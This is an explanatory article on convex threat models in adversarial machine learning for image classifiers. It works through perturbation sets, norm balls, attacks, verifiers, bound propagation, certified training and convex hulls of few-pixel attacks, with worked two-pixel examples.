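# Convex threat models: adversaries that can move an input anywhere in a convex set

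## What does it mean to let an adversary move an input anywhere in a convex set?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. The best-known examples are pictures. Locus Lab, Zico Kolter's research group, demonstrates the effect with a neural network that correctly labels 95% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attacker who may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its full range, too little for a person to notice, reduces the network's accuracy to zero.

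No model can withstand an attacker who may submit anything, so work on defences starts by specifying what the attacker may do. In a convex threat model, the attacker may replace an input with any point in a convex set around it (roughly, a set with no dents, holes or gaps), and the defended model must answer correctly at every point in that set.

The idea comes from robust optimisation, which handles problems with unknown numbers by enclosing those numbers in a bounded "uncertainty set" and looking for a solution that holds up for every value in it. According to Wong and Kolter's *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), Xu and colleagues used this approach in 2009 to build linear classifiers that tolerate altered inputs. In 2015 Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear model becomes more robust to adversarial examples if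 its training penalises the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which specialists in robust optimisation already knew. Early work on adversarial examples measured an attack by distance. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Szegedy and colleagues looked in 2013 for the shortest change, in Euclidean length, that would give a picture a chosen wrong label. Aleksander Madry and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They used a set of allowed changes, typically everything within a fixed distance, as the uncertainty set, and trained the model to keep its loss low under the worst change in that set.

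### Threat model, robustness and specification

A threat model assigns each input x a perturbation set S(x), the set of inputs that the adversary may put in place of x. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly this definition and gives the customary sizes. On CIFAR-10 the adversary may move each value by up to 8/255, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

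Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, add the requirement that S(x) never be empty, so that the adversary always has something to submit. If S(x) contains only x, there is no adversary and the problem is ordinary classification. Enlarging S(x) for every x makes the adversary stronger, and the lowest error any classifier can achieve stays the same or goes up.

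A classifier that computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score is robust at x if it predicts the correct label y on every point of S(x). The margin at an input x′ is the score of y minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is right. Robustness at x therefore means that the smallest margin on S(x) is positive. Some papers require only that the prediction stay the same across S(x), a weaker condition that a model can meet even if it labels every version of a frog image "truck".

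Robustness in this sense is local, meaning that it concerns one input and its surroundings. Researchers usually report the share of test inputs at which a model is robust.

A specification combines the perturbation set with a property that the output must have for every input in the set. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call these the pre-condition and the post-condition. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) lists post-conditions other than a correct label, for example that an output should only rise when a certain input rises, or that a network should never predict an unsafe label for inputs in a given region. People call a specification convex when its perturbation set S(x) is convex, and the same S(x) can be used with different post-conditions.

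Whoever defines the threat model chooses S(x), since nothing in the network determines it. The set is a stand-in for "inputs that ought to get the same answer", which is hard to define. For example, *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) asks whether an image and a crop of it should count as similar, and whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should.

### The segment test

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. In symbols, if u and v are in the set and λ is between 0 and 1, then λu + (1 − λ)v is also in the set. If u and v are images, λu + (1 − λ)v is a cross-fade between them. So if S(x) is convex and the adversary may submit either of two images, the adversary may also submit any cross-fade between them.

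Two pixels are enough to see how the test works. Let 0 stand for black and 1 for white, and let x be the image (0.5, 0.5), two equal greys. Every possible image is then a point in a unit square, with x in the middle. The usual perturbation sets are norm balls, which contain all points within a given distance of x. They differ in how they measure distance, and a radius of 0.1 gives these shapes:

- The ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") norm counts only the largest change to any pixel. Each pixel can move by up to 0.1 whatever the other does, and the ball is an upright square with corners at (0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.4), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.6).
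- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ball is a disc of radius 0.1.
- The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all pixels. The two pixels share a budget of 0.1, and the ball is a diamond with corners at (0.6, 0.5), (0.5, 0.6), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.4).

The image (0.6, 0.6) lies in the square but not in the disc or the diamond. The image (0.57, 0.57) lies in the square and just inside the disc, at a distance of 0.099, but its ℓ1 distance is 0.14, which puts it outside the diamond. Equal radii therefore describe quite different adversaries, and the difference grows with the number of pixels. In two dimensions, the diamond has half the area of the square. With ten pixels, the ℓ1 ball fills less than one part in three million of the ℓ∞ ball.

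All three pass the segment test because of the triangle inequality. The distance from x to a blend of u and v is at most the same blend of the distances from x to u and from x to v, so if neither of those exceeds 0.1, the distance to the blend cannot either. Cullina and colleagues use a general form that covers every ℓp norm with p at least 1. They fix one convex set B, symmetric about the origin, and let S(x) be the set of all points x + b with b in B. In other convex threat models, S(x) may be asymmetric about x, and its shape may change from one input to the next.

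Suppose instead that the adversary may change either pixel by up to 0.1, but not both. The perturbation set is now a plus sign centered at x. It contains (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6), but their midpoint, (0.55, 0.55), changes both pixels and lies outside the set, so the set is not convex. Limits on how many pixels may change generally produce nonconvex sets, even though such limits are natural to state.

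### Boxes, simplices, zonotopes and hulls

A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. The square and the diamond are polytopes. The disc is convex but is not a polytope, because finitely many linear inequalities cannot produce its curved edge.

Boxes and simplices are common convex sets. In a box, each coordinate varies independently between a lower and an upper bound, so the ℓ∞ ball is a box. A simplex is the set of non-negative weights that sum to one, which is useful for describing mixtures. If the adversary may submit any weighted average of three given images, the weights range over a simplex and the possible inputs fill the triangle with those three images as its corners.

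A zonotope is the image of a box under a linear map plus a constant, and it can describe pixels that change together. For example, suppose the adversary chooses two numbers a and b between −1 and 1, then adds 0.1a + 0.05b to the first pixel and 0.1a − 0.05b to the second. Changing a brightens or darkens both pixels, and changing b adjusts the contrast between them. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), the reachable images fill a tilted rectangle with corners at (0.65, 0.55), (0.55, 0.65), (0.35, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.35). The smallest box around it allows each pixel to range from 0.35 to 0.65 and has more than twice the area. That box also contains points the adversary can't reach, such as (0.65, 0.35).

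That box is an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that contains the true perturbation set. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) explains that such sets are useful because any input verified on the larger set is also verified on the original. But a failure on the larger set does not prove a failure on the original, because it may occur at a point the adversary could never submit. The tightest convex over-approximation of a set is its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The hull of the plus sign above is the diamond.

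Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an adversary who respects this limit can use only the part of S(x) inside the box of valid images. That part is still convex. If two points lie in both S(x) and the box, so does the segment between them, because both sets are convex. For example, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around the image (0.95, 0.5) loses the strip where the first pixel exceeds 1, which leaves a smaller box with the first pixel between 0.85 and 1.

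Software often instead computes the altered picture first and then resets any value above 1 to 1. For a box this gives the same set, but for other shapes it may not. Suppose the adversary can add the same amount, between 0 and 0.1, to both pixels of (0.95, 0.5). Before the reset, the possible images form a straight segment. After it, they form a bent path from (0.95, 0.5) to (1, 0.55) and then to (1, 0.6), which is not convex because it doesn't contain the straight segment between its ends.

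### Attacks, verifiers and certified training

An attack is a search through S(x) for a point where the model errs. Locus Lab's attack on a CIFAR-10 model computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value, and repeats this twenty times. In a batch of 50 images, the model classifies 47 correctly before the attack and none after it. A successful attack proves that the model isn't robust on S(x), because it has found a counterexample, but after a failed attack the model may be robust or the search may have been poor.

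A verifier is a program that tries to prove the specification. It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and pass positive ones through, deciding this is NP-complete. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives the worst-case running time of complete verification as exponential in the size of the network. An incomplete verifier saves time by computing a lower bound on the smallest margin. A positive bound proves the specification, but if the bound is negative, the network may still be robust, since the bound may be too low.

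*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) describes attacks and verifiers as bounding a model's robustness from opposite sides. An attack overestimates robustness because it can miss counterexamples, while an incomplete verifier underestimates it because it can miss proofs. The gap appears even in toy problems. Locus Lab trained a small network to separate twelve points in the plane, drew a square perturbation set around each, and ran an incomplete verifier, which certified eight. Three of the other four squares crossed the network's decision boundary, so they could not be certified. The last square lay visibly on the correct side, but the verifier still failed to certify it.

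Ideally one would train a network on its worst-case loss over S(x), but computing that is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at a point found by an attack, which never exceeds the worst-case loss. Certified training in its original form uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed by an incomplete verifier. Wong and Kolter used this method to train a digit classifier with a provable error below 5.8% on MNIST against any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. Certified training reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, and De Palma reports that newer methods, which blend the adversarial loss with the upper bound, have made this reduction smaller but not eliminated it.

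### Inputs, parameters and activations

"Convex" describes several objects in this literature, and papers do not always make clear which. In a convex threat model, the convex set is S(x), a set of inputs.

Many changes have a few controls, such as an angle or a brightness factor, and people often limit the controls instead of the pixels. Jordan and colleagues let an adversary rotate an image by up to π/24, or 7.5 degrees. The allowed angles form an interval, which is convex, but the rotated images need not form a convex set. For example, suppose a made-up control t runs from 0 to 1 and sets the first pixel of the two-pixel image to t and the second to t². Then t = 0 and t = 1 give (0, 0) and (1, 1). No value of t gives their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), because the first pixel is 0.5 only when t = 0.5, and the second pixel is then 0.25. A convex set of controls always gives a convex set of inputs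 when the pixels are a linear function of the controls plus a constant, as with the zonotope above.

The remaining use of the word concerns the network. Wong and Kolter use the name adversarial polytope for the set of outputs that the network produces from the points of S(x). Despite the name, this set is generally not convex for a network with several layers, even when S(x) is a box, because of the ReLU units. The graph of a ReLU is a bent line, which is not a convex set, although the ReLU is a convex function, as *CAPM* (2024) notes. If a unit's input can range from −1 to 1, the pairs of input and output include (−1, 0) and (1, 1), but their midpoint (0, 0.5) is not on the graph. Wong and Kolter replace the bent line with the triangle whose corners are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Doing this at every unit gives a convex outer approximation of the activations, the numbers that the units compute,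 and turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program, which standard software can solve. The triangles allow combinations of activations that no input produces, but they don't change S(x), so the adversary gains no new inputs. In the twelve-point experiment, the perturbation sets were exact squares, and the missing certificate was due entirely to the triangles.

The word "adversary" can refer to a search procedure used in training as well as to a real attacker. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) trains networks with an "adversary" that searches inside the convex relaxation for points where verification fails. Some of these points may not correspond to any image, so a person attacking the finished network could not use them. The method reached 58.1% certified robustness on CIFAR-10 against changes of 2/255, up from 53.9% for the best earlier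 result.

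## Why does it matter whether the set is convex?

The perturbation set of a photograph contains far more images than any program could try one by one, so attacks and verifiers have to work without listing them. Most of their methods only need to maximise a linear function over the set and find the point in the set nearest to a given image. Both operations usually take little computation when the set is convex.

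### The largest value of a linear function

A linear function multiplies each pixel of an image z by a weight and adds up the results, which gives w·z = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ. The support function of a set gives the largest value of w·z on the set for any weights w. The smallest value is the support function at −w with its sign reversed.

The common convex sets have short formulas. Here x is the centre of the set and ε is its radius:

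- Box with half-widths r₁, …, rₙ: w·x + r₁|w₁| + … + rₙ|wₙ|
- ℓ∞ ball: w·x + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)
- ℓ2 ball: w·x + ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²)
- ℓ1 ball: w·x + ε times the largest |wᵢ|
- Ellipsoid, meaning all points x + Au with u in the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around the origin: w·x + the Euclidean length of Aᵀw
- Convex hull of listed points v₁, …, vₖ: the largest of w·v₁, …, w·vₖ

In a box, the adversary moves each pixel to whichever end of its range raises the weighted sum. In an ℓ1 ball, the total change across all pixels is limited, and the best attack puts all of it on the pixel whose weight is largest in absolute value. Every point in a convex hull is a weighted average of the listed points, so the sum at that point can't exceed the largest sum at a listed point.

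In the three ball formulas, ε multiplies a norm of the weights. This norm is the dual of the norm that defines the ball. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

These formulas settle the robustness of a linear classifier exactly. Suppose a classifier answers "frog" when 3a − b − 0.65 is positive and "truck" otherwise, where a and b are the two pixels of an image. The frog image (0.5, 0.5) has a margin of 0.35. An adversary with radius 0.1 can lower the margin by 0.1 times the dual norm of the weights (3, −1):

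- ℓ∞: 0.35 − 0.1 × 4 = −0.05, at (0.4, 0.6)
- ℓ2: 0.35 − 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.034, near (0.405, 0.532)
- ℓ1: 0.35 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.05, at (0.4, 0.5)

So the classifier is robust on the disc and the diamond but not on the square. The nonconvex plus sign, where only one pixel may change, also gives 0.05, because a linear function has the same maximum and minimum on a set as on its convex hull. Convexity matters more when the model isn't linear.

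### Linear bound propagation

A neural network's margin is not a linear function of the input, but a verifier can look for a linear function that never exceeds the margin on S(x). If that function's minimum on S(x) is positive, the margin is positive everywhere on S(x). *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes this method, linear bound propagation, as the basis of state-of-the-art verification.

A network with two ReLU units is enough to show the steps. The units receive a + b and a − b, and the margin is the first unit's output minus the second's, minus 0.75. Pixel values are never negative, so the first unit always passes on a + b unchanged, and the margin is a + b − 0.75 − max(0, a − b). At (0.5, 0.5) it equals 0.25. On the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, the verifier proceeds as follows:

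1. It bounds the input of each unit. By the box formula, a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. It replaces the second ReLU with a straight line. The margin subtracts this unit's output, so the line must lie above the ReLU. The line 0.5(a − b) + 0.1 does, and it touches the ReLU at both ends of the range.
3. It substitutes the line into the margin, which gives the lower bound 0.5a + 1.5b − 0.85.
4. It minimises this bound over S(x). The value at the centre is 0.15, and the adversary can lower it by 0.1 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.2, which leaves −0.05.

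The verifier therefore fails to prove robustness, although the true smallest margin on the square is 0.05. The straight line in step 2 causes the difference.

In a deeper network, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) explains, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing one layer at a time until the bound depends only on the input. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) calls the last step concretization. For ℓp balls, this step uses the dual-norm formula. Other sets need a different minimisation, and the paper gives one for a list of permitted word substitutions, which is not a convex set. The last step therefore depends more on being able to compute the set's support function than on the set being convex.

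Convexity also doesn't guarantee a tight bound. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that when S(x) is an ℓ2 ball, linear bound propagation builds its linear function for the smallest box around the ball and uses the ball only at the end. The corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the corners are about 55 times as far away.

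For example, in the two-unit network, if S(x) is the disc of radius 0.1 but the range of a − b still comes from the square, the final bound is 0.15 − 0.1 × √2.5, or about −0.008, and the proof fails. On the disc, a − b stays within ±0.141. Using this range raises the bound to about 0.021, and the proof succeeds.

Chiu and colleagues fix this in deep networks with a method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that takes more computation but can account for how units vary together. They keep the slope of the linear function and raise its constant term as far as the ball permits, which adds one parameter per layer. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 units, the standard verifier α-CROWN certified 2.5% of the test images against ℓ2 changes, and their version certified 63.5%.

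### Linear programs

Wong and Kolter's linear program replaces each ReLU with a triangle and optimises over the image and the activations together. Its feasible set contains every combination of pixel values and activations for which the image is in S(x) and the activations satisfy the linear layers' equations and the triangle constraints.

If the feasible set is convex, every local optimum of a linear objective is also a global optimum. If a solver stops at one point while a better one exists elsewhere in the set, the segment between them lies in the set and the objective improves steadily along it, so a small step toward the better point would have improved the objective.

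The triangles don't help unless S(x) is convex too. With a box or another polytope, the problem is a linear program. With an ℓ2 ball, it has one quadratic constraint but is still convex. To encode the plus sign exactly, however, the program needs a yes-or-no variable for which pixel changes, and solving a program with many such variables can require searching a huge number of combinations.

On the two-unit network, the linear program gives −0.05, the same as linear bound propagation. The program's solution is the image (0.4, 0.4) with the second unit's output at 0.1, which the triangle allows even though that unit outputs 0 on this image in the real network.

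Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class is slow, so Wong and Kolter use the dual problem, a companion program in which any feasible solution gives a lower bound. They compute such a solution with one backward pass through a slightly modified network. For an ℓ∞ ball, ε appears explicitly only as the multiplier of an ℓ1 norm. For another ℓp ball, they replace the ℓ1 norm with the dual of the ℓp norm. In 2019, Salman, Yang and colleagues derived a similar dual for any convex S(x) in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The set enters this dual through its support function.

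Salman and colleagues also tested how much relaxations of this kind could improve, using more than 22 CPU-years to solve the tightest version that relaxes each layer separately. The smallest successful attack they found was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius they could certify. Better solvers for the same relaxation would not have closed that gap.

### Attacks that stay inside the set

Locus Lab's attack on CIFAR-10 is a projected gradient attack. Whenever a step leaves S(x), this kind of attack projects the input back into the set by moving it to the nearest point of S(x).

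If a convex set is closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, it has exactly one nearest point to any image. If two points were equally near, their midpoint would also be in the set and would be nearer than either. In the plus sign, which isn't convex, the points (0.58, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.58) are equally near to (0.58, 0.58), so an attack has to choose between them arbitrarily.

How hard it is to find the nearest point depends on the set:

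- For a box, the attack clips each pixel to its allowed range.
- For an ℓ2 ball, it shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.
- For an ℓ1 ball, it reduces the size of every pixel's change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total is ε. Changes of 0.12 and 0.04 with a budget of 0.1 become 0.09 and 0.01.
- For the hull of many listed images, it has to solve a separate optimisation problem at every step.

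When the allowed set is the intersection of an ℓ2 ball and the valid pixel range, many attacks shrink the change to fit the ball and then clip the pixels to between 0 and 1. The result lies in both sets, so the attack is valid, but it may not be the point in the intersection nearest to the input before these two steps.

The Frank-Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, avoids projection. At the current image z, the attack computes the gradient of the margin and finds the point v in S(x) that has the smallest dot product with that gradient. It then moves part of the way from z to v, to (1 − γ)z + γv with γ between 0 and 1. Because S(x) is convex and contains both z and v, it also contains the new image. If the set is not convex, like the plus sign, the new image can fall outside it.

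Finding v requires the same computation as computing the support function. For an ℓ∞ ball, v is a corner. For an ℓ1 ball, v changes a single pixel by the full budget, so an attack that starts at x has changed at most ten pixels after ten steps. For the hull of listed images, v is one of the images, which the attack finds by going through the list. This is much easier than projecting.

### Building and cutting convex sets

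Three operations turn convex sets into convex sets:

- Intersection: this is why S(x) stays convex when one keeps only its valid images.
- A linear map, with or without an added constant: it sends segments to segments. This is why every zonotope is convex.
- Sum: adding every point of one convex set to every point of another gives a convex set. An adversary who can shift the overall brightness and also change each pixel slightly has a perturbation set of this kind.

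The support function of a sum of sets is the sum of their support functions. For the image of S under a matrix A, the support function at w is that of S at Aᵀw. There is no equally short rule for intersections.

A union of convex sets is usually not convex. For example, a plus sign is a union of two segments, but a straight line between the tips of two adjacent arms leaves the shape. A threat model that lets the adversary do "this or that" is therefore usually not convex, even if each option is convex on its own.

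The strongest verifiers use branch and bound, a search that relies on the fact that intersections of convex sets are convex. When a bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part separately. A hyperplane (a line when there are two pixels) divides S(x) into its intersections with two half-spaces. Both pieces are convex, so the verifier can bound them with the same method and keep splitting.

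In the two-unit network, the diagonal a = b cuts the square into two triangles. Where a is at least b, the second ReLU passes its input on, and the margin is 2b − 0.75. Where a is at most b, that unit outputs zero, and the margin is a + b − 0.75. The margin is linear on each triangle, so its minimum is easy to calculate. The minimum is 0.05 on both, so the margin is positive across the whole square, which the earlier bound could not prove. But k undecided units can lead to as many as 2ᵏ pieces, so the verifier needs to settle most branches early, before they split further.

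Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give a fast way to minimise a linear function on a box after a cut. The linear classifier from earlier has a smallest margin of −0.05 on the square. If a cut leaves only the triangle where a ≥ b, then b − a is never positive on the triangle, so adding β(b − a) for some β ≥ 0 never raises the margin there. The minimum of this sum over the whole square, which the box formula gives as 0.35 − 0.1(|3 − β| + |β − 1|), is therefore a valid lower bound on the margin over the triangle. The bound is −0.05 when β = 0 and 0.15 for any β from 1 to 3. The exact minimum on the triangle is also 0.15, reached at (0.4, 0.4).

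Zhou and colleagues prove that the best β gives the exact minimum for a single cut in any number of dimensions. They find this β by sorting at most n candidate values. With several cuts, they adjust one multiplier at a time. In their tests, a round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi at comparable accuracy. On some benchmarks, the method reduced the number of pieces by 96%.

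The cut is a hyperplane only for units in the first layer. A deeper unit switches on along a bent surface in the space of images, so for these units the linear bounds from bound propagation give a half-space that contains the needed region.

### What convexity does not make easy

Convexity of S(x) does nothing to the network, whose margin generally has many peaks and valleys on the set. Exact verification of ReLU networks stays NP-complete even when S(x) is a box. A proof of this can start from logic puzzles in which true-or-false variables must satisfy conditions such as "p or not q". Let each variable be a pixel between 0 and 1, with 1 for true, and build a network that adds up two kinds of penalty:

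- For each condition, a ReLU computes a penalty that is zero when the condition holds. For "p or not q" it is max(0, 1 − p − (1 − q)), which simplifies to max(0, q − p).
- For each variable, the network adds p − max(0, 2p − 1), which is zero only when p is exactly 0 or 1.

The total is zero somewhere in the box exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total stays positive could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which no known method can do. The box is about as simple as a set can be, so the difficulty comes from the network. Salman and colleagues report that Reluplex, a complete verifier from 2017, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change for a network with 5 inputs and 300 units. Verifiers have improved greatly since then, but their worst-case running time is still exponential.

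Gradient attacks can also miss the worst point of a convex set. Suppose only the first pixel's value, a, may vary, from 0.4 to 0.6, and the margin is 0.06 − 0.4 max(0, a − 0.48) − 2 max(0, 0.44 − a). An attack that starts at a = 0.5 follows the gradient to 0.6 and stops there with a margin of 0.012. The model errs at 0.4, where the margin is −0.02. An attack with small steps reaches 0.4 only if it starts below 0.44, because the margin is flat between 0.44 and 0.48, and above 0.48 the gradient moves the attack toward 0.6. A random start falls below 0.44 one time in five, so ten random starts would all miss the error about 11% of the time.

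Some inputs stay undecided because attacks can't break them and verifiers can't prove them robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an example with handwritten digits and ℓ∞ changes. A linear-programming verifier certified 14% of the inputs, and a semidefinite one certified only 22%, partly because it failed to converge on some inputs. Running them one after the other certified 36%. The model's robust accuracy was at most 48%, so about 12% of the inputs remained undecided.

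### Certificates that do not use convexity

Some certificates are based on a distance instead. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks with a known Lipschitz constant L, which means the output moves by at most L times the distance the input moves. If a two-class model predicts by the sign of a single score, the prediction can't change until the input has moved by at least the size of the score divided by L. For the linear classifier above, L is √10 in the ℓ2 norm, so the certified radius is 0.35/√10, or about 0.111.

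This argument doesn't use segments. Brau and colleagues define robustness for any space with a distance, including spaces where a blend of two inputs makes no sense. The certificate holds for a set of any shape, as long as all its points lie within the radius. Its weakness is that L is hard to know. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid value but usually a much too large one, so researchers build networks whose layers have small constants. Even so, Chiu and colleagues used this product to certify 47.5% of the images against ℓ2 changes on the CIFAR-10 network where α-CROWN certified 2.5%.

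Randomised smoothing gets its guarantee from a noise distribution. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Moving the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies, and if the shift is small, the old and new distributions overlap so much that the most common answer can't change. The overlap depends only on the ℓ2 distance moved, so the certified region is an ℓ2 ball. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has probability p, above one half, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58. In practice one can only estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. The noise can also be added to a parameter such as a rotation angle instead of to the pixels.

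### Two results about learning

Convex constraint sets also appear in learning theory results about how many training examples a robust classifier needs. The usual measure of a family of classifiers is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Families with a larger VC dimension generally need more examples. Half-space classifiers, which split d-dimensional space with a hyperplane, have VC dimension d + 1.

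Cullina and colleagues define the adversarial VC dimension as the largest number of labelled points on which the family can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers, where a classifier counts as wrong at x if it errs anywhere in S(x). For half-spaces, they require S(x) = x + B, where B is nonempty, closed, convex and symmetric about the origin. The adversarial VC dimension is then d + 1 minus the dimension of the largest linear subspace contained in B. A bounded set such as an ℓp ball contains no line, so the adversarial VC dimension is d + 1, the same as without an adversary. If the largest subspace in B is a line, it is d.

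The proof uses the support function of B. A half-space with weights w classifies every point of S(x) correctly when x is on the correct side and its distance from the boundary, measured with B as the unit ball, is greater than 1. That distance is the score at x divided by the support function of B at w. Rescaling every classifier so that the divisor is 1 makes the distance a linear function of the classifier's parameters, so the standard counting argument for half-spaces applies. The adversary may still raise the lowest achievable error, but the upper bound on the number of examples needed to get close to that error does not grow.

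A convex constraint ensures that the adversary does not raise the VC dimension of half-spaces, but it does not ensure this for other families of classifiers. Cullina and colleagues consider classifiers on the d-dimensional grid of points with whole-number coordinates, where each classifier labels one point positive and all others negative. This family has VC dimension 1, but its adversarial VC dimension is at least d when the adversary may change every coordinate by up to 1.

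The second result explains why a common training penalty makes linear classifiers more robust. Training a support vector machine means finding weights w and a bias b that keep the sum of the hinge losses small. The hinge loss of an example x with label y, either 1 or −1, is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), so it is zero only when the example is classified correctly with y(w·x + b) at least 1. Training usually also adds a penalty c‖w‖ for large weights, called regularisation.

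*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves that training a support vector machine with a penalty c‖w‖ on its weights is equivalent to training it without the penalty against an adversary who moves the training examples. The result holds if no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly and the distances the adversary moves the examples, measured in the dual norm, add up to at most c. Since the data are not separable, every classifier gets at least one example wrong. The adversary can raise the loss on that example by exactly c‖w‖ by moving it a distance c, and no other way of dividing c among the examples raises the total loss more. Because the two norms are dual, an adversary limited in the ℓ∞ norm corresponds to an ℓ1 penalty on the weights.

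A threat model usually gives the adversary a separate budget for each input. With m training examples, this allows up to m times as much total change as a single shared budget, and the equivalence no longer holds in this form. The penalty then moves inside each hinge loss, where it has no effect on examples classified correctly by a wide enough margin.

The theorem doesn't need convexity either. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor include an adversary who can move only one example but can choose which one. The possible disturbances then form a union of balls, one for each example. This union is not convex, but the penalty is still c‖w‖.

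## What is gained and lost when a non-convex set is replaced by its convex hull?

An attacker who can overwrite any three pixels of a picture has a non-convex perturbation set, as does one who can choose between a tiny change to every pixel and a large change to one. A verifier built for convex sets can still handle these attackers by working on the convex hull, but the proof then fails if the network misclassifies an image in the hull, even one the attacker can't submit.

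### Linear functions cannot tell a set from its hull

Let S be a compact set, which means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. For any weights w, the function w·z then has a largest value M on S. The hull of S consists of all weighted averages of finitely many points of S. Take one such average, z = λ₁s₁ + … + λₖsₖ, where the λs are non-negative and sum to one. Then

w·z = λ₁(w·s₁) + … + λₖ(w·sₖ) ≤ λ₁M + … + λₖM = M.

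So no point of the hull gives a value above M. The hull contains S, so some point of it gives the value M, and the two maxima are equal. The same argument with −w shows that the minima are equal.

Linear bound propagation uses the perturbation set only to find the maxima and minima of linear functions, first to bound each unit's range and finally to bound the margin. If the same lines replace the ReLUs, every bound is the same on S and on its hull. Such a verifier therefore loses no precision by switching to the hull, as Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*.

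But whenever the method proves that the margin is positive on S, it also proves this for the whole hull. The proof must therefore fail if the network errs anywhere in the hull, even outside S, however well the verifier handles the ReLUs.

A network can be robust on a non-convex set but not on its convex hull. One example is the plus sign around (0.5, 0.5), on which only one of the two pixels a and b may change. Suppose the margin is 0.52 − b + max(0, b − a), which equals 0.52 minus the smaller pixel. On the plus sign one pixel is always 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.02 and the network is robust. The hull is a diamond that contains (0.55, 0.55), where the margin is −0.03. Linear bound propagation replaces the ReLU with a line c(b − a) that lies below it, with c between 0 and 1. Setting c = 0.5 gives a bound of −0.03, and no other line can improve on it because −0.03 is the exact minimum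 on the diamond.

A complete verifier can prove robustness here if it keeps track of the true set. Each arm of the plus sign is convex, so the verifier can bound the two separately. On the horizontal arm b is 0.5, and the line with c = 0 gives the bound 0.52 − b = 0.02. On the vertical arm a is 0.5, and c = 1 gives 0.52 − a = 0.02. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. If the verifier instead starts from the diamond and splits only on whether the ReLU is active, it will eventually find (0.55, 0.55) and report an error that the adversary can't cause.

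If a non-convex set is made up of two convex pieces, checking each piece separately is better than checking the convex hull. Separate checks become much harder as the number of pieces grows. For example, an adversary who may change any three pixels of a 784-pixel MNIST digit can choose from about 80 million sets of three, and each set is a separate piece to check.

### A few altered pixels

In a few-pixel attack, the adversary changes at most t pixels, each to any value in its range. The resulting images form an ℓ0 ball, where ℓ0 is the number of changed pixels. The smallest box around this set usually contains every possible image, because the adversary can give any single pixel any value. No useful network gives the same answer for every possible image, so a verifier that accepts only boxes can't directly prove that a network resists the attack.

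Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe the hull exactly. For an altered image, let fᵢ be how far pixel i has moved, as a fraction of the distance from its original value to the end of its range in that direction. If the range is −1 to 1 and the new value is 0.3, the fraction is 0.3 for a pixel that started at 0 and 0.4/1.7, or about 0.235, for one that started at 0.7. They prove that the hull consists of the images in the box whose fractions add up to at most t. The limit on the sum defines a polytope that resembles an ℓ1 ball stretched by a different amount in each direction, and the hull is the intersection of this polytope with the box. In a colour image, fᵢ is the largest fraction among the pixel's three colour values, since an attacker who changes a pixel may change all three.

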